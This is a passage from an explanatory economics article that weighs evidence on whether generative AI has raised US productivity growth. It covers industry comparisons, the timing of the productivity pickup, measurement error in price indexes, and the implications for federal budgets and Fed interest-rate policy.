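Other industry comparisons give mixed results. Syverson found that industries with more AI use had a larger pickup in productivity, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. It was weak largely because of retail, which improved a lot with little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, but he admits that dropping an inconvenient industry puts him on "thin statistical ice". Luck tried six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and none predicted which industries' productivity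 accelerated through 2024.

The most favorable evidence comes from the information sector, where productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the Kansas City Fed's breakdown suggests that the sector's gains have shifted toward data processing, hosting and publishing. Companies in these industries sell computing power and software, so some of the gain may come from owning more data centers.

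The Kansas City and Syverson tests rely on a Census survey that counts a firm as an AI user whether it has automated a whole department or occasionally uses a chatbot. Since most use is still shallow, the tests could miss large gains at a few firms.

### Did the pickup start too early?

Carollo and colleagues rely more on timing in their Fed staff paper, released on November 12, 2026. They review evidence on AI investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity, and find that US productivity growth rose mostly before the current generation of AI could have affected it. This fits Syverson's dating of the faster trend to mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT, when spending on AI was still small. Americans had also been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates, and Jefferson mentioned the high rate of business starts at Wessel's event.

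This is a good argument against AI as the original cause, but a weaker one against AI as a cause now. If the pandemic's effects were fading while AI's contribution grew, total growth could stay near 2.2%.

The paper is also older than its release date suggests, because its authors did most of the analysis in June. Other tests use still older data. Luck's industry figures end in 2024, and the Kansas City Fed's end in mid-2025. AI models have become considerably more capable since then, and more people use them at work. The BLS published industry TFP data for 2025 on November 20, according to its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*. Economists should now be able to repeat some of these tests with another year of data.

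Together, the tests make it unlikely that AI caused most of the pickup. They can't rule out a contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the data. Newer data could change this conclusion, but national productivity growth of 2.1% over the year to September doesn't suggest a surge that the older tests missed.

### What the statistics leave out

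All these tests depend on measuring output correctly, and some kinds of improvement are hard to measure. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index. If the index overstates inflation by one percentage point, measured growth in both output and productivity will be about one percentage point too low.

The usual difficulty is measuring changes in quality. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of a smartphone that costs $800, the same as five years ago, but has a better camera and a faster processor. Its price has really fallen, because the buyer gets more phone for the same money, but a price index that doesn't adjust for quality will miss this. AI software raises the same difficulty. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have gone up, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. To the extent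 that customers are paying for a better product, statisticians should count the increase as output instead of inflation.

Productivity is even harder to measure in health care, which has no obvious unit of output. Patients want to get better, but treatments are much easier to count than improvements in health. If AI helps a radiologist find a tumor earlier, the patient may live years longer while the number of scans stays the same. If AI prevents a hospital stay, measured output could even fall.

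Official statistics can also understate productivity because they don't measure firms' investment in reorganization, which is known as the J-curve problem. Syverson, who helped develop the idea, says that with earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade and add up to a double-digit percentage of productivity.

### How much can mismeasurement hide?

Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by 1.2% a year from 1987 to 2009 and then fell very slightly through 2023, which is odd for a sector responsible for more than two-thirds of corporate patents and research spending. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) trace nearly all of the earlier growth, and the later slowdown, to makers of computers and electronics. TFP in that industry grew by more than 7% a year before 2009 and by 1.2% a year afterward.

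Researchers who suspected that the official figures missed improvements in quality compared two sets of prices for similar goods. Consumer price indexes adjust more fully for quality than the producer and import price indexes that statisticians use to calculate industry output. For durable goods such as computers and appliances, annual price changes were 2.6 percentage points higher in the producer and import indexes than in the consumer indexes.

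That gap can't simply be added to productivity growth, because manufacturers also buy each other's products. If the statistics miss an improvement in computer chips, they understate both the chipmaker's output and the computer maker's inputs. The second error makes the computer maker look more efficient than it is. Atalay and colleagues used data on which industries buy from which to estimate the net effect. They found that between 1997 and 2023 official figures understated annual TFP growth by an estimated 0.65 points in manufacturing as a whole, 1.38 points in durable goods and 0.35 points in nondurable goods. Outside manufacturing, the figures overstated it by an estimated 0.25 points.

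An error of 0.65 points a year would hide a gain of about 9.5% over 14 years, enough to turn manufacturing's stagnation since 2009 into slow growth. But the estimates depend on the method. In their 2025 version, Atalay and colleagues put the understatement for durable goods at 1.7 points and found no error outside manufacturing.

The study concerns quality adjustment in general and doesn't measure AI's effects. It also doesn't imply that productivity in the whole economy is much higher than it looks, because the error goes in the other direction outside manufacturing, which is by far the larger part of the economy.

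Measurement error could hide an AI boom only if the error has grown in the past few years. If the statistics understated growth by half a percentage point every year both before and after 2022, true growth would be higher in both periods but the pickup would be the same size. Atalay and his co-authors found that the error was slightly smaller after 2009, so it can't explain the slowdown that puzzled Wessel in 2017. Their data end too early to show whether it has grown since.

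Syverson is right that slow measured growth wouldn't prove AI was having no effect, but the statistics would also show slow growth if AI were doing very little. Someone who believes in hidden gains needs separate evidence of them, such as the two sets of prices Atalay and his co-authors had. Managers' opinions are weaker evidence. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives who said AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The measurements may be missing some of the gains, or the executives may be too hopeful about a technology they have just paid for.

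### Budgets and interest rates

Governments have to make decisions before economists settle whether AI is raising productivity. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included a productivity boost from AI in its main forecast for the first time. CSIS reports that the CBO estimates that lowering productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points would add about $300 billion to federal deficits over ten years.

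Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has argued that AI productivity allows lower interest rates, because an economy that can produce more can grow without pushing up prices. He has a task force studying the economic effects of AI, according to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, replies that an *expected* boom can call for higher rates, since people may start spending the gains before they arrive, a risk that Jefferson also raised with Wessel. If the Fed cuts rates because of a productivity gain that turns out to come mostly from slow hiring, inflation could rise. But clear evidence in TFP could take years to appear.
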